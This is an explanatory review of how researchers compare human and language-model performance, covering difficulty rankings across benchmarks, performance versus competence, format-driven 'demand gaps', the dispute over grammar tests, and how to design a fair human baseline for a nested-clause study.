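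## Whether the same tasks are hard for people and for models

METR ranks tasks by how long they take people, and most other comparisons rank levels by a feature that makes them harder for people, such as the number of clauses or steps. Applying these rankings to models means assuming that the same levels are harder for them, which isn't always true. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, could solve River Crossing with 100 pairs but had trouble with five. If a level that is harder for people is easier for a model, the model's accuracy rises where people's falls, and a change in the gap between them is poor evidence of how difficulty affects either one.

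Researchers usually use a rank correlation to check whether the same tasks are hard for people and for models. They order the tasks from easiest to hardest for people, do the same for models, and calculate how well the two orders match. Spearman's correlation, a common version, is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

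The clearest evidence of a mismatch comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of easy questions that Google researchers published in November. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three variants that change details such as the names or the layout but keep the task the same. More than half of the prompts include a picture. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The text-only tasks include editing strings of letters and following strict formatting rules.

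The top five of 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. For the human baseline, four people answered each of 315 candidate seed prompts using pen and paper, but no calculator, search engine or character counter. Individual answers were right 80.3% of the time on the candidates and 90.8% on the 136 prompts that the researchers kept.

People did worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76%) and on reasoning and language (77%), and best on vision (84%). Models did best on mathematical and symbolic tasks (98%) and worst on vision (83%). Across 19 narrower subcategories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Object counting and reading text in images were among the easiest subcategories for people and the hardest for models.

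With only 19 subcategories, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.85 to −0.25, so its size is uncertain but its sign probably isn't due to chance. Some subcategories are also very small. Only two families of logical deduction remain in the final benchmark, so the models' results on it depend on two seed prompts.

Many of the human errors were slips. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of four people left out a letter or added one. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to the person rather than to a flaw in the question. People understand such tasks but find them tedious, so their low scores on symbolic tasks may partly reflect impatience.

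### Selecting items by who fails them

Every seed prompt had to make at least one of five models fail at least once in four tries. This rule could produce a negative correlation by itself. Someone looking for a sum that a good model gets wrong has to try longer or more awkward sums, which more people also get wrong, whereas a very easy picture can be enough to make a model fail. The questions would then be hardest for people in the areas where models are strongest, even if people and models broadly found the same ordinary questions hard.

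Kelly and colleagues warn against comparing people's absolute scores in each category with the models' scores. The human scores come from all 315 candidates and the models' scores from the 136 final seeds, and the researchers wrote every candidate to make models fail. They consider the order of the categories comparable, but the selection may have distorted the order too.

A second rule also raised the human scores. The researchers kept a seed only if at least three of its four raters had solved it, so the human score on a retained seed can't be lower than 75%. Applying this rule to the 315 candidates was enough to raise the average from 80.3% to 90.8%, and removing flawed questions later didn't change it. Some of the rise is due to luck, because a question that 70% of people can solve passes the rule about two times in three, and its recorded score then averages 84%. A new group of people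 would therefore probably score somewhat below 90.8% on the same seeds.

The rule also hides any agreement about difficulty among the questions that remain. Models scored 89% on the seeds that all four people had solved and 93% on those that three had solved. But a question that one person missed may be just as easy as one that nobody missed, so human difficulty probably varied too little for the models' scores to follow it.

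Selecting questions that people find hard can also favour models. *KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024) collected Korean exam questions and the accuracy of the people who sat the exams, which averaged 62.6%. It then built its test set from the questions with the lowest human accuracy. GPT-4 scored 60% on that set, but this isn't directly comparable with the 62.6%, which includes the easier questions. According to the paper, some of the exams attract more professional candidates than others, so a question's human accuracy also depends partly on who took it.

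### Sixteen right answers out of sixteen

Kelly and colleagues wanted to measure whether models succeed every time. They asked each model every prompt six times and calculated the probability that four answers drawn at random from the six would all be right. This is 1 if all six are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are and 0 otherwise. They then multiplied the probabilities for the four prompts in a family to get the chance that all 16 drawn answers are right. A single mistake in a family's 24 answers cuts its score from 100% to 33%.

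The top five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% on a single try to 63.0%. The drops would be larger if mistakes were spread evenly across prompts. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, and 16 independent answers at that rate would all be right only 70% of the time. It scored 92.4% because its mistakes were concentrated on a few prompts.

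People answered only the seeds, once each, which Kelly and colleagues list as a limitation of the study. It would be a poor estimate of human consistency to multiply 90.8% by itself 16 times, which gives 21%, because people's mistakes are presumably concentrated too and a careful person might make almost none. The nearest human figure is that all four raters were right on 86 of the 136 seeds, or 63%, while the top five models gave four right answers in a row on 94% to 97.5% of prompts. However, four different people vary more than four attempts by one model. The 85.8% is therefore useful for comparing models, but it isn't evidence that they are less consistent than a person.

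In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant got 78 wrong answers out of 108, and the other three prompts got 11 in total, although the researchers had judged all four to be equally difficult. Without human answers, we also can't tell whether the variant contains something that only models find hard or whether people would have found it hard too.

The order of difficulty for a model can depend on how much it reasons. On the measure that requires 16 right answers, Gemini 4 Carbon with low reasoning effort scored 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic families and 66.8% on vision families, which matches the order for people. With high effort it scored 97.5% and 69.9%, reversing the order.

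### Where the rankings agree

The Dutch word puzzles in van Noord and Voors (2026), *The Shared Word*, also from November, show much more agreement between people and models. Each puzzle gives three clues to one Dutch word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a profession all lead to "advocaat", which means lawyer and is also the coach's surname. Nine native speakers gave three answers between them to each of the 200 test puzzles, and 54% of their answers were right. The table groups the puzzles by how many of the three human answers were right and shows how three models did on each group.

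| Right human answers | Puzzles | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 43 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| 1 of 3 | 47 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 53 | 41.5% | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 57 | 55.8% | 78.9% | 95.3% |

All three models did better on the puzzles that more people solved. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning set to the maximum, solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three people had missed. Its scores vary by 23 points between groups of puzzles, compared with 48 for GPT-4.1, but in log odds the variation is almost equal, at 2.0 and 2.1. The same puzzles seem to be hard for Sol, but it is good enough that most of its scores are close to the highest possible score. Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, scored between 2% and 8% on every group, which is too low for the order of its scores to mean anything.

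The agreement is probably stronger than the table suggests, because three answers per puzzle give only a rough measure of difficulty. If half of all people can solve a puzzle, there is still a one in eight chance that all three answers will be wrong.

Van Noord and Voors also found that puzzles were easier when their answers appeared more often in Dutch newspapers, with a rank correlation of 0.34 for people and 0.45 for models. People and models both learn Dutch words by encountering them, so rare words are hard for both. Nobody chose these puzzles because a model had failed them, which may be another reason the result differs from Google's.

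*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that can process images with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The children and models answered the same questions on six tasks: maths, vocabulary, sentence understanding, theory of mind, pattern puzzles and mental rotation (deciding which of two shapes is a rotated copy of another). Larger models' accuracy on the six tasks was more closely correlated with the children's, but even the best models agreed with the children less than two random halves of the children agreed with each other. Each correlation is based on only six tasks, so it has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

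Within tasks, how easy a question was for children and how often a model got it right were mostly positively correlated, but only weakly. Children were relatively better than models at addition and relatively worse at fractions. Flat shapes were easier to rotate than solid ones for children, but harder for models. All the models were close to chance on mental rotation, and among the maths questions they did worst at counting objects in pictures. Tan and colleagues didn't select questions that models fail, so the trouble with counting in Google's test is probably a real difference between people and models, even if selecting such questions exaggerated it.

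Part of the rise in agreement with model size comes from how agreement is measured. When a model gets almost every question right or almost every question wrong, its scores reveal little about which questions are harder for it. This also hid the effect of difficult sentences in the weakest and strongest models. Tan and colleagues could not calculate a correlation for GPT 5.3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro on maths, because both answered every question correctly. A low correlation may therefore mean that different questions are hard for the model and for people, or only that the test was too hard or too easy for the model.

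### What people expect to be hard

People who use a model rarely know its scores, so they have to guess which of their questions it will get right, and a natural guess is the ones that look easy. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested this guess on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the openly developed BLOOM families.

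They used five kinds of task, each with its own measure of difficulty:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits, which gets harder as more digits have to be carried
- anagrams of 3 to 20 letters, which get harder with length
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another, which gets harder when that other city is less well known
- science questions from school to graduate level, which people had already rated for difficulty
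- reformatting information, such as shortening the keynotes in a conference schedule, which gets harder with the amount of text and of change

The researchers then asked people how hard they expected the questions to be, and converted all five measures to a scale from 0 to 100 that represents the percentage of people expected to fail. The anagram "efe" (fee) scores 18, "ngiotuq" (quoting) 50 and "elmtweoascnednkg" (acknowledgements) 97. These scores reflect people's expectations, not their measured failure rates.

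Models did worse on tasks that people expected to be harder, with high correlations nearly everywhere. But people's expectations were a poor guide to where a model could be trusted. None of the LLaMA models got 60% of answers right even at the easiest level, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on the easy ones. Newer models also more often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In a second study, people judged whether models' answers were right, and they reliably caught the errors at very few levels of difficulty.

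The study left out models that use tools or elaborate reasoning. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues have since collected dozens of examples of the same problems in four later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because they picked the examples themselves, the collection is evidence that these models still got some easy questions wrong in 2024, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

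Google's test gives a better idea of how the best models do now. On its mathematical and symbolic families, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% for getting all 16 answers right, even though every prompt had made some earlier model fail. That is close to the error-free region that the 2024 study looked for and didn't find. Performance is much further from error-free on vision, where Astra scored 90.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%, and the cheapest models still fail often on simple text.

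### Demand levels from 0 to 5

Some of the same researchers then tried to build difficulty scales that don't depend on any particular group of test-takers, in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). Their test, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, each rated from 0 to 5 on 18 scales. Eleven scales are for abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are for knowledge. The other two are for how unusual a question is and how much work it contains, which are close to auxiliary demands. For example, a question with ten simple sums is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, though the arithmetic is no harder.

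GPT-4o assigned the levels by following a written guide with three examples for each level. Five of the researchers labelled a sample of 900 questions, and GPT-4o's labels agreed well with their consensus (0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good).

The researchers tried to make a given level mean the same thing on every scale by tying it to the share of people who could answer. They started from the knowledge scales, where the levels correspond roughly to stages of education, and estimated that about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve a question at level l. They also formally define a question's level as the highest l for which a group of 10^l people would contain at least one solver 95% of the time. The definition should say "lowest", because a bigger group is always more likely to contain a solver. The last column of the table shows what the corrected definition implies.

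| Level | Knowledge scales | Rule of thumb | Formal definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elementary school | nearly everyone | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | Middle school | 1 in 10 | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | High school | 1 in 100 | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | Undergraduate | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5 and above | Graduate | 1 in 10,000 | under 0.03% |

Zhou and colleagues call this a rule of thumb and leave a proper calibration to future work. The rule can't be right for every scale. They illustrate the scale for understanding other minds with the Sally–Anne task, in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look. They suggest that the task may be at level 4, which would mean that one person in 1,000 should be able to solve it. But psychologists designed it for young children, and nearly all adults pass it. The agreement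 between GPT-4o and the researchers shows that they read the guide in the same way, but not that the guide is right about how many people would succeed.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers plot its accuracy at each level, using only questions whose levels on the other scales are no higher than their level on this one. They call this plot a characteristic curve. They then fit a logistic curve to it, and the model's ability is the level at which it would be right half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science, and it got 62% of the questions on that curve right. If the set contained 500 copies of every level 5 question, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

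The fitted curves slope downwards partly because the researchers add an artificial point with zero accuracy at level 20 and give it half of the total weight. Even a model with the same accuracy at every level would get a falling curve. Better evidence that the levels are in the right order for models is that, across the whole test, accuracy tends to be lower at higher levels on most scales.

The levels also predict which questions a model will get right. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a simple program to predict success from a question's levels. The program's score is the probability that it rates a question the model got right above one the model got wrong, so 0.5 is chance. The average score was 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entire benchmarks that the program had not seen. A language model trained on the text of the questions scored 0.79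 on new tasks. None of the 15 models is newer than early 2025, so these figures are almost two years out of date.

ADeLe also explains some puzzling results. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on one set of maths problems and 13.3% on another. Its quantitative reasoning ability is 4.5. A typical problem in the first set requires level 2, while those in the second are around level 4, with some demands at level 5.

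All 15 test-takers were models, so ADeLe has no accuracy curve for people. Zhou and colleagues say they don't assume that people and AI systems share a structure of abilities. The program that predicts success is trained separately on each model's results, so it could work well even if people would rank the same questions' difficulty quite differently.

### One scale for both

A single difficulty scale can't fit both people and models if the order of difficulty is different for each. Suppose that people count objects in pictures more accurately than they solve logic problems, and that models do the opposite. If all the questions have the same slope and chance level, the logistic curve can fit people's scores only if counting has the lower difficulty, and models' scores only if counting has the higher one. Separate scales for separate abilities avoid this contradiction, because people can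 then have a high ability in vision and a lower one in logic. But the children's results suggest that some differences in order, such as whether flat or solid shapes are easier to rotate, occur within a single ability.

A study that varies difficulty in only one way needs less agreement between people and models. Accuracy only has to fall from each level to the next for both people and the model, which researchers can check from the scores. If it does, "harder" means the same thing for both, and it is reasonable to ask which scores higher at each level. The steps between levels may still differ in size for people and the model, as they did for METR's shorter tasks.

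People would have to answer ADeLe's questions before its levels could serve as a common scale. Nobody could answer all 16,108, but researchers could use the method from the children's study, where each child answered about 200 questions on average, chosen to suit their ability, and item response theory was used to estimate their results on the rest. That would probably work up to about level 3. At level 5, where one person in 10,000 is supposed to succeed, researchers would have to test about 30,000 people to be 95% sure of seeing at least one right answer. The best models in the ADeLe study already scored well above zero at that level.

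## Giving people and models comparable conditions

Scores from people and a model answering the same questions are comparable only if the test conditions are too. People's scores in the studies above depended on whether they could look back at a sentence, and on whether they had 15 minutes with a long text or had already read the book. Models lose points for other reasons, such as answering in the wrong format. When a test-taker does badly, researchers need to know whether the ability is missing or something else about the test lowered the score.

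### Performance and competence

Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows, from performance, which is what the speaker does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should make the same distinction when they compare people with machines. Native English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" by accident, although they know the verb. They also stumble over long nested sentences, which Firestone attributes to limited memory and attention rather than gaps in their grammar.

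Developmental psychologists have long had this problem with children. Babies who drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry may still know that unsupported objects fall, because a baby with poor control of its hands would drop toys anyway. When psychologists showed infants objects that either rested on a surface or seemed to float, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

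Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees who grow up around people don't learn to speak, but that may only be because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who lived with human children. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned the syntax. Firestone considers this much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

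Two of Firestone's three recommendations for fairer comparisons are to give machines human limits and to give people a machine's limits. Image-recognition programs sometimes mislabel a picture after a change too small for people to notice. When researchers made the programs view images through a model of the human retina, the changes that still fooled them also made people mistake a cat for a dog at a brief glance. In an example of the second approach, a program labeled a pattern of noise a crossword puzzle. Nobody would describe the pattern that way, but people who had to choose from the program's own labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict.

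Firestone also recommends using different materials for people and machines if the same ones would be unfair to either. In one experiment, people recognised cropped images almost perfectly down to a certain size and then suddenly failed, while the programs' accuracy declined gradually. The researchers had chosen the crops to suit people. When other researchers chose crops to suit the programs, the programs' accuracy also fell suddenly. The shape of an accuracy curve can therefore depend on whether the difficulty levels were designed for people or for programs.

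Defenders of models or of people can misuse this distinction by blaming any failure on the test. To guard against this, researchers can remove the suspected obstacle and test again, as the psychologists did with infants and with Nim. What counts as an obstacle depends on the purpose of the test, as it did with the notation in algebra problems. Letting people take notes on a nested sentence is fair in a test of whether they know the grammar, but it would spoil a study of how much nesting they can follow in their heads.

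### The demand gap

Hu and Frank found that auxiliary demands usually lower the performance of smaller models most. They tested 13 models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four kinds of problem. For each kind, they compared a more demanding way of asking with a less demanding one.

| Problem | More demanding | Less demanding | Does the gap shrink with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
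| Completing a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Pick from listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Trick questions | Write the answer | Pick from two answers | Not significantly |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about the next word | Read off the word's probability | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Spotting the grammatical sentence | Answer a question about two sentences | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |

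Picking an answer from a list is easier for a model than writing one, even though both depend on the same probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 20%, three listed wrong answers 5% each, and spreads the other 65% over everything else it might write. It will write the right answer one time in five, but if researchers only check which of the four listed answers is most probable, it will be marked correct every time.

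The grammar test used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The less demanding method checks which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The more demanding method asks the model which sentence is more grammatically correct, so the model also has to process the question, including the term "grammatically correct".

Hu and Frank call the difference between the two scores the demand gap. They measured it in log odds for three kinds of problem and as a difference in log probability for word prediction. The gap was generally smaller for larger models, though it hardly changed with size in the Pythia family. They also tested digit patterns and word prediction in a 7-billion-parameter model at ten points in its training. On both tasks, the ability appeared earlier in training with the easier method, and the interaction between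 training and method was significant.

Guessing could produce some of this pattern. Suppose a model writes the right answer 1% of the time, and guesses among four options when it doesn't know. It will score about 26% on multiple choice, 3.5 higher in log odds than when it writes its answer. A model that writes the right answer 80% of the time would score 85% on multiple choice, a gap of only 0.35. The second gap is a tenth of the first, although neither model had trouble with the question format. The trick questions show a related problem. In one, a coat and a chair cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the question is what the coat costs. The right answer is $1.50 and the tempting one is $3. Small models gave slightly more probability to the right answer than to the tempting one, but much more to odd answers that weren't on the list.

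The grammar results are better evidence, since guessing would score 50% with either method. But some models scored close to chance when they had to answer questions. None of the 13 models had been trained to follow instructions, so questions may have been an especially poor way to test them.

The study included no people, but the same reasoning applies to them. Suppose a model would match people exactly, except that an unusual answer format lowers its log odds of answering correctly by one at every difficulty level. The model would trail by 3 points where people score 98% and by 17 where they score 85%, so a researcher might attribute the model's lower scores to task difficulty when the format is the only cause. An auxiliary demand that affects only people, such as having to remember a story, would distort the comparison in the model's favor.

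Hu and Frank couldn't test closed models because their method needs the probability of each word. The closest recent test also used open models. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, gave 19 models 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences, one correct by the standard norm and one not. They compared the probabilities of the two sentences and also asked each model which was correct, once in each order. Ten models chose the same position, first or second, on more than 95% of the pairs, whichever sentence was there. One model scored third highest on the questions even though it chose the same sentence in both orders less than a fifth of the time.

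The models that could answer a question were not always larger than those that couldn't. A 12-billion-parameter model without instruction training chose answers by their position, while a 4-billion-parameter model with instruction training chose the same sentence two times out of three. So the demand gap in small models may depend as much on the kind of training as on the number of parameters.

Probabilities don't measure only grammar either. Ukrainian has a special form for addressing someone by name, so "Oleh" becomes "Olezhe". The models gave the correct form the higher probability in only 15% of sentence pairs, but chose it 33% of the time when asked. On every other kind of sentence, the probabilities gave the better score. The models had probably seen the incorrect form more often. A 12-billion-parameter model with extra training on Ukrainian got 95% of these pairs right after an adjustment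 for sentence length, so comparing probabilities can work for this form.

For the strongest current models, evidence on auxiliary demands comes from studies with other aims. In HopToM, for example, a multiple-choice format greatly raised Claude Opus 5.5's score but not GPT-6 Sol's. Guessing among seven options earns only 14%, so it can't explain most of that rise. A capable model can still score much lower because of how a question is asked, and researchers can't predict from size alone which models will.

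### The dispute over language tests

Conditions like these are largely why researchers argued for so long about whether people understand grammar better than models. In 2023, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked 80 people and three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. People did better. The models tended to answer yes whether or not the sentence was correct, and they often changed their answers when asked again.

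Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that this tested whether the models could talk about grammar. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the feature under test, and compared the probabilities the models gave the two. The models scored at or near 100% on every construction except centre-embedding, on which people had scored 47.1%, slightly below chance. People were also more likely to accept a sentence if the models gave it a higher probability than its partner, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 for the two models. Some of that agreement probably arises only because both people and models separated the correct sentences from the incorrect ones.

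They also objected that people in the original experiment had pressed one of two keys, while the models had written free answers that the researchers then scored. When the models got the same prompt as people, the bias towards yes disappeared in three of the four, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people, although two older models stayed near chance. They questioned parts of the answer key too. It marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of people accepted sentences of this kind.

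In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argued that Hu and colleagues had held people and models to different standards. People judged one sentence at a time, but the models had a partner sentence to compare it with. Leivada and colleagues reasoned that if probability reflects grammaticality, some probability cut-off should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences without pairing them. The best cut-off they found classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for one model and 58% for the other.

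*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains why a probability cut-off would fail to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, even for a model that knew the grammar perfectly. The probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to express its message and on whether it contains an error. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns "The moons emerge" a lower probability than "The moon emerge", because people seldom write about several moons. Suppose one message is a thousand times rarer than another, and an error makes a sentence a hundred times rarer. The ungrammatical sentence with the common message will still be ten times as probable as the grammatical one with the rare message. Comparing two sentences with nearly the same message removes that difference. Tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese showed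 the overlap between the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that this account predicts.

This answers the argument about cut-offs but not the complaint that people and models are held to different standards. People can judge a sentence on its own, but a model can't do so from probabilities alone. A fair comparison would either give people pairs too or ask people and models the same question about single sentences. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues asked both the same question, and the result depended on the model. The Ukrainian study comes close to testing people on pairs. Two of its authors, both native speakers, judged 368 pairs without the answer key and matched it on 97.0% and 98.9% of them, but they had helped design the test, so they are hardly typical readers.

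Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) also moved away from questions about grammar. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, they asked 400 people and seven models questions about short texts. One text is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Together, the models scored at chance. The best, GPT-4, got 83% right, compared with about 90% for people. Each person and model answered each question three times. Depending on the model, all three answers agreed on 66% to 83% of the questions, while people's answers almost never changed.

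The study also compared GPT-4 with the best people, because critics might want models represented by their best performer. Of the 400 people, 51 got a perfect score, which GPT-4 did not. This comparison is unfair to the model, because picking the top 13% of people after seeing their scores partly selects for luck. Comparing people with the average model is also a poor test, because the average mixes systems of very different quality.

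Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, suspected that people had done so well because they could reread the text after seeing the question. They gave the same items to 120 new people, half of whom saw the text and question together, while the rest saw the question only after the text disappeared.

| Test-taker | Correct answers |
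|---|---|
| A model from OpenAI's o1 family | 100% |
| People, text and question together | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| Falcon, an open model with 180 billion parameters | 76% |
| People, text gone before the question | 73.0% |

People therefore did better than GPT-4 when they could reread the text and worse when they couldn't. Goldberg and colleagues regard the version without rereading as the more natural test of comprehension, and for spoken language it is. But a model still has the text in its input when it answers, while people who can't reread have to rely on memory, so the version with rereading is the more comparable one. In that version, people did slightly better than GPT-4 and clearly worse than the newer model.

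The answer key lowered the scores of both people and models. Two-fifths of the items are about actions that people usually return, such as kissing, hugging or greeting. If Mary kissed Alice, the expected answer to whether anyone kissed Mary is no, but a reader might reasonably assume that Alice kissed her back. People and the weaker models both made more errors on these items. Goldberg and colleagues also rescored the models' free answers and judged the original scoring wrong or ungenerous for 25% of them.

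In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) accept that model size matters but maintain that larger models still don't understand language as well as people do. The models in this dispute date from 2024 or earlier, so it is more useful for learning how to run such comparisons than for judging whether people or current models would do better.

### What to ask of a human baseline

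Testing conditions can change human scores enough to reverse the conclusions drawn about many models at once. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this by having 120 people, 100 of them online, answer 960 two-option questions about pictures under four conditions.

| | Question shown after the picture | Question also shown before it |
|---|---|---|
| Picture shown for 0.08 seconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
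| Picture shown for as long as people wanted | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Of 20 models, 13 beat people who only glimpsed the picture, and 6 beat people who saw the question first and took their time. Of 101 papers that introduce tests of this kind, 52 report no human score, another 28 don't state how many people took part, and only one mentions a time limit. Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and letting them look for as long as they like, since this is closest to how models take the test. They don't treat the resulting score as the limit of human ability, because people couldn't zoom in on small details.

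The people tested should suit the claim being made. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting the percentage of them that a system outperforms, rather than comparing the system with the average person. Such a sample suits claims about general abilities. Many of its members would score near the lowest possible score on tasks like reading contracts or fixing software, so a group of lawyers or programmers would be more informative for those tasks. Some companies claim in their reports that a model is "above human average" without defining whose average.

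There is no standard number of participants. Kang and colleagues had a median of six online answers per question in each condition, and Ying and colleagues had about ten per question. These samples are large enough to estimate an average over hundreds of questions, but not to show that one question is harder than another.

Ying and colleagues paid $15 an hour. Pay matters because people stop trying, whereas a program can repeat a task without tiring, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out. A flat fee per question rewards speed, and bonuses for accuracy helped triple people's scores on deeply nested beliefs. A good baseline therefore includes pay for the time the task takes, a bonus for right answers, and short sessions. Kang and colleagues also included eight attention checks and kept only participants who failed at most two.

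Burnell and colleagues ask that people and models get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. If a model's prompt has three solved examples, people should see the same three. They prefer to test a whole AI system, including its built-in tools, but acknowledge that a system can then look more intelligent merely because it has better tools, like a person with a calculator. Identical conditions aren't always fair, though. A one-minute time limit hardly affects a model but may greatly lower a person's score, and a prompt that a model understands at once may confuse people who have never seen such a test. Practice questions with feedback can reduce that disadvantage, provided that the model gets the same questions and answers in its prompt.

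Readers can judge these choices only if researchers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Under the standard, developers should describe who took part in a human baseline, how they were recruited and encouraged to do their best, what they scored, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. The standard covers only reporting quality, so a report on a badly designed baseline could meet it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three company reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that they differed noticeably from what it recommends.

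### A design for one study

Suppose researchers want to know whether nested clauses reduce a model's accuracy more than people's. They could test five levels, from one nested clause to five. A level 2 item might be "The baker that the nurse that the pilot thanked called sat down", with the question "Who called the baker, the nurse or the pilot?" Its matched baseline describes the same events without nesting: "The pilot thanked the nurse who called the baker who sat down." Any of these people could plausibly do any of these things, so common sense doesn't reveal the answer. Each question offers two options from the sentence, which keeps chance accuracy at 50%, and the questions cover every clause, not just the innermost.

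Each person answers 40 questions, four nested and four not at each of five levels, and never sees both versions of an item. With 200 people, each version gets 800 answers at each level. How precise the average is depends on the number of sentences as well as the number of people. The table gives the standard error of a human score of 75%, assuming that true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 15 points across people and also across sentences.

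| Sentences per level | People | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 2.9 points |
| 40 | 400 | 2.7 points |
| 80 | 200 | 2.4 points |

Doubling the sentences helps more than doubling the people, and it is cheaper because a short program can build the sentences from lists of jobs and verbs. The plan therefore uses 80 per level. The model needs more because it may give the same answer every time it sees a sentence. If it does, repeating the sentences won't reduce the standard error, which is 4.8 points for a score of 75% on 80 sentences. With 400 sentences per level, including the 80 that people see, the standard error falls to 2.2 points. Even then, a gap of less than about six points at a single level could be chance.

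A pilot with about 40 other people and a separate set of sentences shows which levels are usable. A level is usable if both people and the model score between 60% and 95% on the nested version, and the study needs at least three such levels to describe how the gap changes. The strongest current models may score too high to leave three usable levels, since two nested clauses were already too easy for GPT-5. The researchers could then ask for a full list of who did what to whom, which is harder for everyone, or test a less capable model. If they still can't find three levels, they should report whether people or the model scored higher and make no claim about how the gap changes.

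People and the model get the same instructions and the same two solved examples. The sentence stays on the screen with the question, just as it stays in the model's input. The order of the two options varies across people, and the model answers every question in both orders. People have no time limit, but the researchers record how long they take. At half a minute per question, a session lasts 20 minutes and pays $5 ($15 an hour), plus 10 cents for each right answer.

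Deciding whether people may take notes is harder, because a model in thinking mode writes out its reasoning. One solution is to recruit two groups of 200 people, one with an on-screen box for notes and one without, and to run the model with thinking mode on and off. The researchers state beforehand that they will compare people who can take notes with the model in thinking mode, and they report all four accuracy curves. Paying the participants costs between $2,000 and $3,600, depending on how many bonuses they earn.

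The model runs without tools and with an output limit high enough that it never reaches it. The report gives the model's exact version, the test date and the reasoning effort. Answers in the wrong format and questions that people leave blank count as errors in the main analysis, and the researchers publish the number of these errors at each nesting level. If format errors rise with nesting, they may account for part of any decline in accuracy.

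Before collecting the main data, the researchers publish their analysis plan, including the rule for excluding inattentive people and the decision to use individual averages instead of majority votes. The main measure is the loss in accuracy from nesting, which is accuracy on the unnested version minus accuracy on the nested one, calculated for people and for the model at each level. The researchers test whether this loss differs between people and the model in both percentage points and log odds, allowing for the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. The statistical model accounts for differences between individual people and between sentences, so that 40 answers from one person don't count as answers from 40 different people.

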